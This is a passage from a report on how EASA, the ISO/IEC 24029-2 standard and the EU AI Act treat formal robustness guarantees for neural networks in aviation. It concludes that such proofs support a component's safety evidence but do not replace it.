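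Developers feed the component's measured performance back into the safety assessment, whatever evidence they collect about it. EASA relies on the conventional system-level standard, ARP4754B, to verify the component's requirements once it is part of the complete system. In a later summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) likewise asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, with a clear link to the safety assessment.

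### EASA's trial of formal methods

EASA had already studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. Cofer (2023) explained in a talk that Collins hoped to establish these methods as a means of compliance for several of EASA's objectives. The test case was a network that maintenance staff on the ground would use to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. According to EASA, the project showed that formal methods, supported by statistics, could help check the quality of the data and the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour.

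This was a favourable case, because the inputs are sensor readings with a physical meaning, and a wrong estimate does not steer an aircraft. EASA still concluded that the tools had to scale better before developers could use them on models with many inputs. Verifiers have improved since then, as the 2026 competition showed for networks of this kind. EASA's 2024 remark about local evaluations may therefore no longer describe what verifiers can do for networks with few inputs.

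In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting objectives such as those on the design domain. A company that wants credit for a guarantee over an input region therefore has to negotiate with the regulator how much it counts.

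### The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives region guarantees a larger role because its purpose is to explain how to produce them. Part 2, numbered 24029-2, has been published, but companies in any industry can choose whether to use it. It presents formal proofs as a complement to statistical testing.

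The standard's example of a local property is that every rotation of a car image by up to 5 degrees still gets the label "car". It warns that such a guarantee does not extend to other images in the dataset. Its example for properties that hold over all possible inputs is aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and engineers can define the valid range. According to the standard, this is harder when individual inputs, like pixels, have no meaning.

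ISO/IEC calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which a network operates, and its standard requires that domain to be determined by a set of clearly defined attributes. A stability criterion must hold throughout the stated domain, not just for a set of examples from it. By that definition, certificates around a few thousand test images would not establish that a camera network is stable across its operating conditions.

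The standard also defines reachability as whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in its environment. Checking this requires some description of the environment, so even a standard about proofs for neural networks covers more than guarantees over input regions.

### The robustness duty in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only law among these documents on machine learning, but its robustness requirement does not apply yet. Article 15 will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They will have to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their environment, and providers may use backup systems to achieve this. Where appropriate, providers will also have to guard against inputs designed to make a model fail.

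The article does not set a radius or prescribe a verification method. A certificate could support a provider's claim to have protected a classifier against slightly altered images, but it would not show that the system copes with a broken sensor, which the duty also covers. The Act does not use the term "operational design domain". Its nearest equivalent is a system's "intended purpose", which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies.

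The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation regulation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposal is not binding. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

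### A part of the evidence, and an optional one

None of these bodies accepts a guarantee over an input region in place of evidence about the system. In aviation, a proof about a network can support the case for one component, but the hazard assessment determines how much evidence that component needs and whether a regulator will consider it at all. Assessing hazards first makes sense because the collision-avoidance prototype passed many checks on single decisions and could still steer an aircraft into a collision.

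Region guarantees are not compulsory in aviation either, and Collins reached agreement with the FAA based on design documents, data and tests. In *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance published by the University of York, Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as run-time guards to tie proofs more closely to the system. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed a similar approach for camera networks.

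Regulators have so far kept learned components out of the functions where a proof would be most valuable. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A and B, and intends to revisit this limit as assurance techniques improve. For guarantees over input regions to help raise the limit, developers will have to show how each guarantee supports a requirement derived from the aircraft.
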